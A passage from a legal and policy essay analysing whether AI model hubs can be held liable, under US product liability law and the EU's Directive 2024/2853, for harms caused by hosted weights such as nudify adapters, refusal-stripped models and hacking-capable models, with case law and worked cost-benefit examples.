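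Section 99 is easier on researchers because it doesn't ban possession, but sending a nudify model to a colleague could still count as supplying it. Hubs that want to warn each other about such a model can avoid this risk by sharing its hash instead of the file.

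## Product liability: whether weights are a product and the hub a seller

Laws against abusive tools don't help the hospital attacked with file C, because the developer built the model for general use. Product liability might help. It is often strict, so the hospital wouldn't have to prove that the hub knew of the attacker or was careless.

To win a product liability claim against a hub, a victim has to show that the weights are a product, that they were defective and that the hub was one of their sellers. She also has to show that the defect caused her injury even though someone deliberately misused the model, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. An American hub would also raise Section 230 as a defense. A federal judge in California recently relied on it to dismiss, for now, a suit over scam apps in Google's Play Store (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App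 Scams, For Now*).

### Ideas, formulas and apps

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement of Torts, a summary of injury law that many courts follow, describes a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, qualify if people distribute and use them much as they do tangible property.

Books mostly don't count as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product. Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, and the court held that it had no duty to check the contents.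 A hub would rely heavily on that holding.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) comes closer to model weights because it concerned a very small model, a formula that turns facts about a person into a prediction. A charitable foundation had developed this risk score and given it away, and New Jersey courts were using it to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A mother sued the foundation after a released man allegedly murdered her son. The Third Circuit held that the scoring system wasn't a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially and the system offered guidance instead of anything resembling a tangible good. The decision doesn't bind later courts.

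Ordinary software has also escaped strict liability through licence disclaimers. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a submission to the US government on open models, note that courts have generally let software makers disclaim liability in their licences, which makers of power tools and toys mostly can't do. They want courts to hold AI developers to a higher standard than the rest of the industry. Disclaimers matter less in the example files, though, because neither the pensioner nor the woman in file A accepted a licence.

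In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida judge refused to dismiss product liability claims over an AI app. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The judge held that the app was a product only so far as her claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of any way for users to report harmful conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

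The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to weights. The pensioner could say that her complaint about file B concerns design, because the model lacks refusals that the original had. The hub would say that it concerns expression, because persuasive messages harmed her. Weights also have no age check or report button. Whoever builds an application adds those, so weights are more like a component than a finished product.

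Under American law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a finished product and that work made the product defective. In *Garcia*, the judge let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker because Google had allegedly helped to integrate its models into the app. A hub that only stores weights does not help build them into an application, so the victim would have to show that the weights themselves were defective.

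### What would count as a defect

In many states, a person suing over an injury from a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. Courts in other states also consider whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect.

For file C, the hospital could argue that the developer should have trained the model to refuse requests for help with intrusions. But anyone with the weights can remove refusals, as the maker of file B did, so the hospital would have to show that refusals would have stopped this attacker. Making the model worse at finding flaws in code would also make it less useful to the people who fix them. Courts have mostly rejected the argument that an ordinary handgun is defective because criminals can shoot people with it. In 1985 Maryland's highest court created a special liability for makers of cheap handguns that it considered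 useful mainly to criminals, but the state's legislators and voters had abolished it by the end of the decade. The hospital would be asking for a broader liability than Maryland's, since most people who use file C have no criminal purpose.

File B is easier to criticise because the original model is already a safer alternative. The modifier did something like taking the guard off a circular saw. When somebody removes a guard and passes the saw on, that person is often liable instead of the manufacturer. The hub could reply that people remove the refusals because they also block legitimate work, and that a determined fraudster can write convincing messages without any model.

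File A works exactly as its maker intended, and because its only purpose is to depict a woman without her consent, no safer version is possible. Under the Restatement, a court may find a design defective even without a safer alternative if the product is very dangerous and has almost no social value. The standard example is an exploding novelty cigar. The comparison is fair, although the cigar burns its user and file A harms only the woman depicted. Courts let bystanders sue over defective products, so that difference need not defeat her claim.

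A child shown in abuse images that the model in file D had memorised could argue that the images are contamination, like glass in a jar of food. Nobody designed the model to contain them, and the developer could have screened the training data. But a court would probably treat this as a design claim, because every copy of file D has the same fault, whereas contamination usually affects only a few jars.

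A product can also be defective because its seller gave no adequate warning. Warnings help when the user wants to avoid the harm. A notice that file B accepts any request might keep a charity from using it in a public chatbot, but it wouldn't deter the fraudster, who chose the file because it does.

### Amazon and the meaning of "seller"

Strict liability covers shops and wholesalers as well as manufacturers. Courts have had to decide whether it also covers a website where other companies sell, and the two best-known rulings, both about Amazon, conflict.

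Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a Hong Kong company trading under another name. The battery exploded several months later and burned her badly. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable even though it had never owned the battery. Amazon had stored it, taken her payment, shipped it in Amazon packaging and restricted the seller's contact with her. The court reasoned that Amazon might be the only company in the supply chain that a customer could realistically sue, and that it could press its sellers to make their products safer and recover its costs from them. In 2021 another California court extended this approach to a hoverboard that the seller had shipped directly to the buyer.

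In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a 19-month-old girl in Texas had swallowed a battery from a remote control that a Chinese seller offered through Amazon. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote, but the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon wasn't a seller, because under Texas law a seller must at some point have held title to the product and given it up.

A hub resembles Amazon in *Bolger* in some ways. It stores the file, presents it on a standard page and delivers it, and the uploader may be impossible to find. But most downloads are free, and a hub has little prospect of recovering costs from an anonymous hobbyist. Under the Texas rule, a hub would almost certainly win. That rule also fits downloads badly, because even a developer keeps its rights in the weights and only licenses copies, so nobody in the chain transfers title.

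A hub that gives weights away might still count as a seller. The Restatement covers businesses that supply products without selling them, including those that give away products, such as free samples, to promote other commercial activity. Hugging Face offers free downloads and sells computing time on the same site. A victim would argue that the downloads bring in paying customers, while the hub would argue that it is like a library with a café, whose free service doesn't exist to promote the paid one. The hub's argument is weaker if it charges for access to the particular file or pays the uploader according to demand.

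Some hubs do more than *Bolger* required for strict liability. SeaArt chose which models to copy from other sites. Civitai trains adapters to order from photographs that users supply, so a court could treat it as the manufacturer of those files. When Civitai runs an adapter and returns a picture, it provides a service, and American courts often exclude services from strict liability. *Garcia* suggests, however, that they may consider whether the application behind the service is a product.

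Many states also protect sellers that neither made nor altered a product. These laws usually make an exception when the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the reach of the courts, which would often be true of file A's uploader. The hub would then have to pay in the cases where it is least likely to recover the money from the uploader.

### Causation when the user commits a crime

A victim has to connect her injury to the hub both in fact and in law. For files B and C, the factual connection is often harder to prove than the legal one, because she must trace the file to this hub. Even then, the hub can argue that its copy made no difference if the wrongdoer would have downloaded the same file elsewhere within minutes.

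In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California relaxed this requirement for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, when the mothers could no longer tell which manufacturer had made their pills. Each manufacturer was liable for damages in proportion to its share of the market. Identical copies of file C are as interchangeable as those pills, and download counts would show each hub's share. But courts have seldom applied the rule to anything other than that drug, and the hospital would first have to prove that the attacker used a downloaded copy.

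Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between a careless act and an injury. They make an exception when the defendant should have guarded against that very crime, as when a landlord leaves a broken lock on a building with frequent burglaries. File A fits the exception well, because sexual misuse is the obvious risk of an adapter with sexual previews. File C fits it less well, because the hospital can argue only that someone was likely to use a good coding model in an attack.

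Stability AI similarly argues in a copyright case that users, not the company, generate the pictures, as PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports. A product liability claimant can reply that manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, an answer a copyright owner may not have. Carmakers, for example, have to design for crashes even though crashing is not an intended use of a car.

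### Injuries that product liability leaves out

American product liability compensates mainly for physical injury and damage to property. Most courts won't apply it to purely financial losses, so the pensioner's claim would probably fail even if she proved everything else. The woman in file A has suffered distress and humiliation, and many states allow compensation for distress without physical injury only in limited circumstances. The best claimant may be a patient, not yet mentioned in the example, whose treatment the hospital had to delay because its computers were down.

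The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate, would remove several of these obstacles. Introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design, missing warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. It defines harm to include financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, so it would cover the pensioner's savings and the woman's humiliation. It would also limit developers' use of contracts to escape liability and require foreign developers to appoint a US agent whom claimants can sue.

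The bill divides responsibility between developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, who use or operate one. Whoever modified file B would count as a developer. A hub that only stores file B doesn't clearly fit either description, although one that runs the model for customers looks like a deployer. So the bill makes it much easier to prove that a product is defective but adds little to the case that a passive hub is responsible for it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and hadn't become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

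### The EU's Directive 2024/2853

The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to account for software. The new rules, Directive 2024/2853, apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern a model released before then, even if people download it for years afterwards.

Article 4 of the new directive counts software as a product, and its recitals (explanatory notes) mention AI systems, which leaves less to dispute in European courts than in American ones. The recitals say that information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product, and neither is the bare source code of software. Excluding information preserves the result of a 2021 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that harmful advice about horseradish in a newspaper's health column did not make the newspaper defective. It seems a weak argument, though one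 a hub could make, that weights are only information, because people run weights to do things.

The more important limit for hubs is in Article 2, which excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A recital adds that putting such software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market unless it's done in the course of a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. So does taking users' personal data in exchange, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A hobbyist who posts file B for free is probably exempt, while a company that posts it to advertise its paid service may not be. An uploader who gates the file by requiring names and email addresses, then uses them for marketing, might lose the exemption.

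It is also unclear which weights count as open source under the directive. The recital describes software whose source code is shared openly and which users may freely run, change and redistribute. Many popular models come with licences that forbid certain uses, and a weights file isn't source code. Garcia and colleagues compare releasing only the weights to releasing compiled software as freeware, which is free of charge but doesn't let people see how it was made. On that reading, much of what hubs host would fall outside the exemption.

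Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open generative AI should meet the same legal standards as proprietary systems, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. He worked as a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models. The EU exemption is wider because it covers non-commercial activity whether or not it is research. It would protect the hobbyist who made file A for his own amusement as well as a university laboratory.

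### When a European platform has to pay

Article 8 sets out who is liable, starting with the manufacturer. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. File B's modifier would therefore count if he acted commercially. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim against the importer, the manufacturer's representative or, if there is neither, a company that stores and ships the goods.

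If she can't identify any of them, she can ask a distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same applies to an online platform that allows consumers to make contracts at a distance with traders and presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform, or someone under its control, was providing it.

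Hugging Face would probably not meet these conditions for file B, because the page displays the uploader's name beside the model's, and a hobbyist who gives files away isn't a trader. Civitai would be more exposed if it sold access to a model under its own branding. If a hub copies other people's models onto its site, as SeaArt does, a court could treat it as a distributor, and a claimant might not need the platform rule. Under the directive, supplying a product free of charge still counts as supplying it if the activity is commercial.

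Two other EU laws support sparing repositories from liability. According to a recital to the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, merely hosting software in an open repository or on a collaboration platform doesn't count as making it available on the market. A host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. Under the AI Act, a developer can lose the open-source exemptions by earning money from AI components, but making them available through an open repository doesn't by itself count as doing so. The European Commission also explained in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models that a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the model's provider.

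Neither law gives victims compensation, but both matter because judges use neighbouring legislation to interpret words such as "distributor", and because under the liability directive they assess a product's safety partly against the requirements in other EU laws. Neither law settles how to treat a hub with a large paid business. The passages protect the act of hosting, but each leaves room to treat the same company differently once it trades in what it hosts.

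On causation, the directive is more favorable to victims than American law. Under Article 13, a company's liability isn't reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage, so if the weights were defective, the supplier couldn't lower the damages it owes by blaming the fraudster. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The victim would still have to explain why a model that follows its user's instructions is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

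The directive is stricter about the kind of damage. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property that they don't use purely for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the woman in file A could claim for a diagnosed depression but not for humiliation alone. Under the recitals, pure economic loss and invasion of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, which rules out claims for the pensioner's savings and the novelist's royalties from file D. The hospital can't claim for its computers, though an injured patient could claim for the injury.

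### The suit against Stability AI

The closest American test of these ideas is a class action over child abuse images, to which lawyers added Stability AI as a defendant in July 2026. NPR reports that the claims against Stability concern the three Tennessee teenagers who brought the original case. According to the amended complaint, the perpetrator made sexual images of them with an app that relied on Stability's image tools. The proposed class against Stability covers people in the United States whose childhood photographs someone turned into sexually explicit material with apps built on its models.

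The complaint challenges Stability's design of Stable Diffusion. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, it alleges that Stability released the first version knowing that it had been trained on abuse images. A filter was supposed to stop the model from generating such images, but other developers could get around it. For version 2, Stability removed explicit material from the training data. Users objected, and the lawsuit claims that the company then weakened the protection in later releases to win them back.

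Version 2 is valuable evidence because Stability built it, and it can serve as the safer alternative design that many states require claimants to show. NPR cites research that found version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher proportion of explicit images. Both findings support the claimants' account of the motive. Stability could answer that users can add explicit material back through further training, so version 2 might not have stopped the people who built this app. It could also argue that version 2 was a worse product for lawful users, which courts take into account.

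Besides defective design, the complaint alleges negligence and public nuisance, meaning harm to the community as a whole. The public nuisance claim would help if a court decided that weights aren't a product. Two federal statutes the lawyers rely on, the Trafficking Victims Protection Act and Masha's Law, may be even more useful. Under Masha's Law, a victim of certain child exploitation crimes can claim $150,000 without proving the amount of her loss. That avoids the difficulty over compensation for distress, but the claimants must prove that Stability itself committed one of those crimes. This is harder to prove against Stability than against a company that generated the images, because Stability's model ran in somebody else's app.

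The case was still at an early stage in August, when two law firms were asking to lead the litigation in San José (O'Brien, 2026, *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). By early December, legal news services had reported no ruling on the claims against Stability.

Most of the other recent suits concern Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers. In a separate case before Judge P. Casey Pitts, four people say Grok altered their photographs (KQED, *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge has refused to pause that case or move it to Texas. Two state attorneys general sued over Grok on 23 November (Rankin 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). A victory in these cases would help people harmed through models that companies host and run themselves.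 We would learn little from it about liability for downloaded weights, because xAI receives every request and can refuse it, while Stability can't see what people do with its weights.

### What a claim against a hub would need

The lawyers had good reasons to sue the developer. Stability, not Hugging Face, chose the training data, decided how much to filter and released each version.

To add a hub as a defendant, the teenagers would have to show that the app's maker got the weights there rather than from another site. They would also need a court to accept that a free download makes the hub a seller, which is conceivable under *Bolger* but very unlikely under *McMillan*. Under strict liability, they would then not have to prove that the hub had done anything wrong, because a seller is liable for a manufacturer's defective design. If the court rejected strict liability, they would need evidence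 that the hub itself was careless, such as by promoting a version after researchers had warned that it contained abuse images. Section 230 would be a more serious obstacle than it is against Stability, because the hub distributed another company's file.

At least one claimant has already sued a hub, though over copyright. In July 2026 EVOX Productions (2026), which photographs cars, named Hugging Face as a defendant alongside Stability AI and two other companies. Part of its case concerns a dataset that allegedly contains 225 of its photographs and has been downloaded from Hugging Face at least 90,000 times, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hugging Face open-source AI platform dragged into AI Copyright Wars* (2026) reports. Because the dataset consists of photographs, this part of the case doesn't raise the doubts about what weights contain. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Hugging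 Face didn't answer the complaint in time and EVOX secured a default. This doesn't show how a court would treat a hub that defended itself, because a default only records that a defendant failed to respond, and judges often set one aside if the defendant then appears.

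## The argument that hubs should pay, premise by premise

Under existing law, most victims can claim little from a hub that only stored a file, at least before anyone complains. Legal scholars have debated for decades, in other settings, whether the law should give victims more. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) applied that term to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. Accountants whose clients commit fraud are one example. A hub cooperates by storing a file, listing it in search results and delivering it.

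The case for making hubs pay has five premises:

1. Hosted weights cause harm to people who didn't choose to risk it.
2. Victims often can't find the uploaders and users responsible, or can't collect damages from them.
3. The hub can prevent some of this harm at a lower cost than anyone else.
4. Liability would make the hub do so.
5. The harm avoided would be worth more than the legitimate uses lost.

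The argument for making hubs pay rests mostly on prevention, because a public fund or an insurer could also compensate victims. A victim could still argue that, in fairness, a company that profits from a risky business should compensate the people it injures, even if paying them prevents nothing.

### Harm to bystanders

The woman in file A has probably never used the hub, which matters in Hua and Spier's economic model of online platforms (*Holding Platforms Liable*, 2024). If a site's own customers bear the harm, understand the risk and can see what the site does about it, a dangerous site loses their business, so it has a reason to become safer even without the threat of a lawsuit. Bystanders can't put that pressure on a site because they aren't its customers.

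Hubs themselves accept that some of this harm is serious. In comments to the US government in 2024, Hugging Face called intimate images made without consent "the most serious and pressing risk factor" of new general-purpose models.

The word "cause" is easier to dispute. Garcia and colleagues, writing for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, want policymakers to count only marginal risk, the harm open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or software such as Photoshop. If the fraudster could have written the same messages with a commercial chatbot, file B added nothing to the pensioner's loss.

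That is the right comparison, but its result depends on the file. File A may have no substitute, although general image tools are making adapters less necessary. For files B and C, nobody has measured how much less fraud or hacking there would be without the weights. The premise is well supported for file A and plausible but unproven for files B and C.

### Wrongdoers who can't pay

Hamdani observed in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that victims and prosecutors were increasingly pursuing internet providers because users were hard to identify. Another reason to pursue providers is that the threat of a large damages award won't make users careful if they have no savings to lose. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) reviewed research on why employers pay for wrongs their staff commit. He found that the case for making a second party pay grows stronger the more the harm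 exceeds what the wrongdoer can afford. Likewise, in Hua and Spier's model, platform liability is unnecessary if the wrongdoers can pay in full.

This premise doesn't hold for every uploader. The developer of file C may be one of the largest companies in the world, and a court that found it at fault could make it pay. The uploader of file A may be the woman's colleague and have a steady salary. The problem then is finding him, and the hub could help with that without paying for what he did. It could verify uploaders' identities and owe damages only if it couldn't name someone for her to sue. The EU's new product liability rules treat distributors in much the same way.

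Such a rule would deter some people from posting adapters of their colleagues. But it would also expose researchers who have good reasons to publish anonymously, and it wouldn't help against a teenager with no money. The downloader who makes the pictures would remain unknown unless the hub also identified everyone who downloads a file.

A defendant's ability to pay isn't enough to justify liability, or victims could sue the electricity company. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) found that making a marketplace liable is less likely to benefit consumers when its sellers can't pay. Liability benefits consumers more if the marketplace can invest in screening those sellers out. For a hub, the equivalent question is whether its staff can tell harmful files from harmless ones.

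### What a hub can prevent cheaply

When viruses and worms were spreading rapidly online, the law professors Lichtman and Posner (2004) made a similar case against immunity for internet providers. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* argued that providers "control the gateway" through which malicious code reaches the public, and should bear some responsibility for stopping it and identifying who wrote it. In a shorter article with the same title, Lichtman (2004) compared providers to a car owner who lends the car to someone who then causes an accident. The comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because a car owner usually knows the borrower, while a hub doesn't know who downloads its files.

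A hub controls how easily people can find a file. GitHub (2024) told the US government that material on the public internet is obscure by default, and that platforms determine whether a model becomes widely available. Hugging Face wrote that a platform can add warnings, restrict access or remove a model, "drastically reducing availability". Both companies were defending open weights, but their comments support the premise that a hub can prevent harm.

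Whether a hub can do so more cheaply than others is less certain. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) warns that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, and that this is difficult to establish. With file A, a moderator who reads the page can see in a minute what the adapter is for, and no one else handles every copy on the site. With file B, the pensioner's bank may be better placed, because it can see an unusual transfer while the hub sees only a download. With file C, the hospital can patch its own computers, while the hub can do almost nothing except refuse to carry capable models. Kraakman's survey notes that liability for a party who can't monitor the wrongdoer is unlikely to reduce accidents.

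Critics of Lichtman and Posner also argued that providers were already acting. Technology Liberation Front (2012), a technology policy blog, presented a paper that accepted the pair's economics but said they had overlooked informal arrangements among providers. According to the paper, these arrangements worked like a legal system, with rules for preventing, punishing and compensating for security failures. If model hubs had anything similar, liability would add little. But users moved thousands of banned likeness models from Civitai to Hugging Face, which suggests that the two hubs weren't cooperating closely.

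### What liability would make a hub do

Hua and Spier's model shows how liability can change a platform's behaviour, and why full liability may be too much. Businesses pay the platform for each contact with its users. Some businesses are safe, while others do more harm than their activity is worth. The platform can't tell them apart without an audit, and more thorough audits cost more.

In an example with invented numbers, a safe advertiser gains $20 from each contact with a user, and a harmful one gains $30. The safe advertiser has a 10% chance of causing a $100 loss and the harmful one a 50% chance, and neither can pay damages. The platform charges $20, the most a safe advertiser will pay. Raising the price wouldn't help, because the safe advertisers would leave first.

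Each harmful contact costs society $20, since the advertiser gains $30 and users lose an average of $50. But without liability, the platform earns a $20 fee from each one and has no reason to audit. If the platform must pay $80 for each injury, it expects to pay $40 per harmful contact and loses $20 after its fee. That equals the loss to society, so the platform audits as thoroughly as it should. If it had to pay the full $100 for each injury, it would lose $30 per harmful contact and spend too much on audits.

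The best award is lower than the full harm because Hua and Spier count the harmful advertiser's gain as a benefit to society. That is standard in economics and reasonable for a careless business. It is much harder to accept for file A, where the gain is a man's enjoyment of sexual pictures of a woman who hasn't agreed to them. If we ignore the $10 that the harmful advertiser keeps after paying the fee, each contact costs society $30, and full liability becomes correct.

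Hua and Spier find that allowing for wrongful removals, which critics of liability worry about most, leaves the best level of liability the same or raises it. The platform in their model loses its $20 fee whenever it blocks a safe advertiser by mistake, so it is already reluctant to block anyone. This result depends on the platform collecting nearly all the value that safe advertisers get from it. It may not apply to a hub that gives files away, because such a hub collects very little of their value.

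Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Kraakman describes this effect, which the law professor Jennifer Arlen identified in 1994. An employer that investigates its staff may prevent some wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence that victims and prosecutors can use against it. Civitai's flag for models of real people, for example, helps moderators but would also help a claimant's lawyer. Kraakman suggests making the company liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor, or preventing its own findings from being used against it.

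A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* (2026) fears the opposite, that negligence law discourages companies from studying risks because a study can later show that the company knew about them. Both effects are plausible. A rule could reduce both effects by listing the checks a hub must run and counting it in the hub's favour that it ran them, whatever they find.

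### Ten thousand files

Even if liability makes a hub screen its files, the screening has to be worth its cost. In an example with invented figures, users upload 10,000 new files, and 1% of them cause an average of $50,000 of harm each. The other 9,900 are worth an average of $2,000 each to the people who use them. Screening costs $20 a file, catches 80% of the harmful files and wrongly removes 2% of the good ones.

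Screening the files costs $200,000. It catches 80 harmful files, which would have caused $4 million of harm, and wrongly removes 198 good ones worth $396,000, so the total cost is $596,000. Whether the benefit exceeds this depends on displacement, the share of the harm that still happens because people get the removed files elsewhere.

| Displacement | Harm prevented | Total cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
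| 0% | $4,000,000 | $596,000 | $3,404,000 gain |
| 40% | $2,400,000 | $596,000 | $1,804,000 gain |
| 85% | $600,000 | $596,000 | $4,000 gain |
| 95% | $200,000 | $596,000 | $396,000 loss |

Screening is worth about $1.8 million at 40% displacement and breaks even at about 85%. If uploaders disguised their files so well that screening caught only 20 of the 100, it would still just break even at 40% displacement.

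The result depends more on how common harmful files are. At 40% displacement, screening loses money if fewer than about one file in 400 is harmful. On a site where most uploads are language or speech models, that favours screening only the riskiest categories, such as adapters that depict real people, over screening everything.

Even when screening is worthwhile, most of the files it removes are harmless. In the example, 198 of the 278 removals (71%) are mistakes, because a small error rate applies to a very large number of harmless files. Having a moderator check all 278 files at $100 each would cost $27,800, but restoring just half of the harmless ones would save $198,000.

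None of the important inputs is known for a real hub. Researchers have counted copies that survive a ban, but a copy on an obscure site probably does less harm than one on Civitai, so those counts don't measure displacement.

The value of a typical good file is just as uncertain. Hugging Face cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, cites research that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. These figures are for losing all open-source software, so they are of little use in estimating the loss of 198 files. Most files on a hub have few users, so wrongly removing one would usually lose little value, but wrongly removing one popular model could lose more than all the other mistakes combined.

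### A hub that earns $5 from a $2,000 file

The calculation so far shows what would be best for everyone, including people who use the files, but a hub that faces a lawsuit makes a different one. Suppose it earns $5 from each file and must pay the full $50,000 whenever one turns out to be harmful, however careful it was. A file with a 0.01% chance of being harmful has an expected cost of $5, so the hub loses money on average on any riskier file.

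At 40% displacement, removing a harmful file prevents $30,000 of harm and removing a good one destroys $2,000 of value. Removal is right only if the chance of harm is above 6.25%, where the expected gain and loss are both $1,875. The hub's threshold is 0.01%, which is 625 times lower. The gap would narrow somewhat if legitimate users could also get some removed files elsewhere. It would also narrow if few victims sued, but even if only one in ten did, the hub would remove any file with a risk of harm above 0.1%.

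Of the 9,722 files that pass screening, 20 are harmful, a risk of about 0.2% per file. That is still 20 times the hub's threshold, so a hub that cared only about money would stop accepting uploads. To stay open, it would have to collect about $123 for each file that passes, to cover the screening and $1 million in damages. A file worth $2,000 to its users could easily justify that charge, but those users are scattered, and a hobbyist who gives a model away has little reason to pay.

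Smaller awards wouldn't fix the incentive either. If the hub paid only $80 per harmful file, its threshold for removal would rise to the correct 6.25%. But catching 80 harmful files would then save it $6,400 in damages, so it wouldn't spend $200,000 on screening.

A negligence rule, which makes the hub liable only if it fails to carry out the $20 screening, works better. Without screening, the hub would owe $4 million for the 80 files it should have caught. With screening, it would owe nothing for the 20 it missed, so it would have no financial reason to remove files that passed. Screening all 10,000 files would still cost $200,000, and they earn the hub only $50,000, so the other $150,000 would have to come from the rest of its business. That is realistic for a hub that sells computing time, but it may not be for a small one.

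Under a negligence rule, a court decides what was reasonable only after someone has been harmed. If hubs can't predict the court's standard, they will again remove too many files, taking down doubtful ones to be safe. A hub also has little reason to correct its mistakes, since it loses only $5 on each file it wrongly removes. To address both problems, lawmakers would have to specify the checks in advance and require hubs to let uploaders appeal.

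Kraakman's survey also supports this preference for negligence. Strict liability normally makes a business shrink until its income covers the harm it causes. That doesn't work well for organisations such as cities and charities, whose income doesn't reflect the value of what they provide, so a negligence rule might suit them better. A hub is a commercial company, but its income doesn't reflect the value of its free downloads either.

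### Openness, certification and control

Much of the public debate has been about whether governments should restrict the release of powerful open models, which is a different question from who should pay after someone is hurt. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on whether to restrict release and received 332.

Hugging Face, GitHub and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued for openness. Hugging Face said independent researchers need access to weights to check developers' claims, and that a model's risks depend on how people use it. GitHub wanted rules to focus on complete AI systems and their uses, particularly applications that make deepfakes easy to produce. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned against broad regulation based on speculative risks and noted that the First Amendment may limit what the government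 can do.

These are good reasons not to ban file C, and they also count against a liability rule so strict that hubs would refuse to host the file. They give little reason to protect file A. Hugging Face said that models built for harassment or intimate images are best compared to malware, and GitHub said its policies wouldn't allow a model modified for malicious purposes. Hugging Face also pointed out that it requires documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads, but that rule wouldn't cover an adapter downloaded by a dozen of a woman's acquaintances.

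NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence wasn't enough to show either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The conclusion was reasonable given the evidence in July 2024, but much more capable models have appeared since. It also has little bearing on the adapters that harm people like the woman in file A, because NTIA was considering models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the learned numbers in the weights).

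Atkinson, who opposes special treatment for open models, accepts that sharing them can help science, but finds little evidence that open generative AI benefits society more than closed systems do, or that it weakens the largest companies. If he is right, the $2,000 value in the example may be too high. But his principle of equal standards for open and closed models is more useful against developers than against hubs. A company that trains and runs a closed model controls the whole process, so the principle doesn't settle what a company owes for storing a model that someone else made.

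Garcia and colleagues propose a compromise for developers. An open model that passed independent tests before release would be treated as leniently as ordinary software, while the developer of an uncertified model would be strictly liable for harms it could reasonably have foreseen. Lawmakers could extend the idea to hubs by protecting those that carry certified models. This would suit file C, whose developer can afford the tests. How to treat modified copies is less clear, because file B may come from a model that passed with its refusals intact. And if hubs were strictly liable for everything uncertified, they would have a strong reason to refuse hobbyists' work, most of which is harmless. Garcia and colleagues recognise that their proposal has limits, and for some misuses of general-purpose models they would rather pursue the people responsible than the developer or the company that deployed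 the model.

Others would put responsibility on whoever controls the use. Buytaert's essay on dri.es assigns deliberate misuse to users. He would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than move access to another country or website. He counts only mass-casualty or similarly widespread harm as catastrophic, so his test would not justify blocking file A, B or C on the facts given. The forum post on no-fault liability goes further and would hold anyone who deploys a model responsible for what it does, as if they had done it themselves. Someone who runs DeepSeek's model at home would be responsible for its actions, and so would Google if it ran another company's model on its own machines.

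This approach gives the right person a reason to be careful, and it leaves a hub free to store general-purpose models. But the woman in file A would still have to find a man who made the pictures on his own computer, the problem that led victims to consider suing hubs in the first place. She would be much better off if he had used the hub's image generator, because the hub would be liable for running the adapter.

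## How each regime would change what is released and where

A liability rule can change what people upload, and where, before any court applies it. Lawmakers could choose full immunity for hubs, notice and takedown, negligence, liability only for purpose-built tools, or strict liability. No country has tried all five on model hubs, so most predictions are inferred from how other platforms responded when their legal risks changed.

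### The 2018 exception to Section 230

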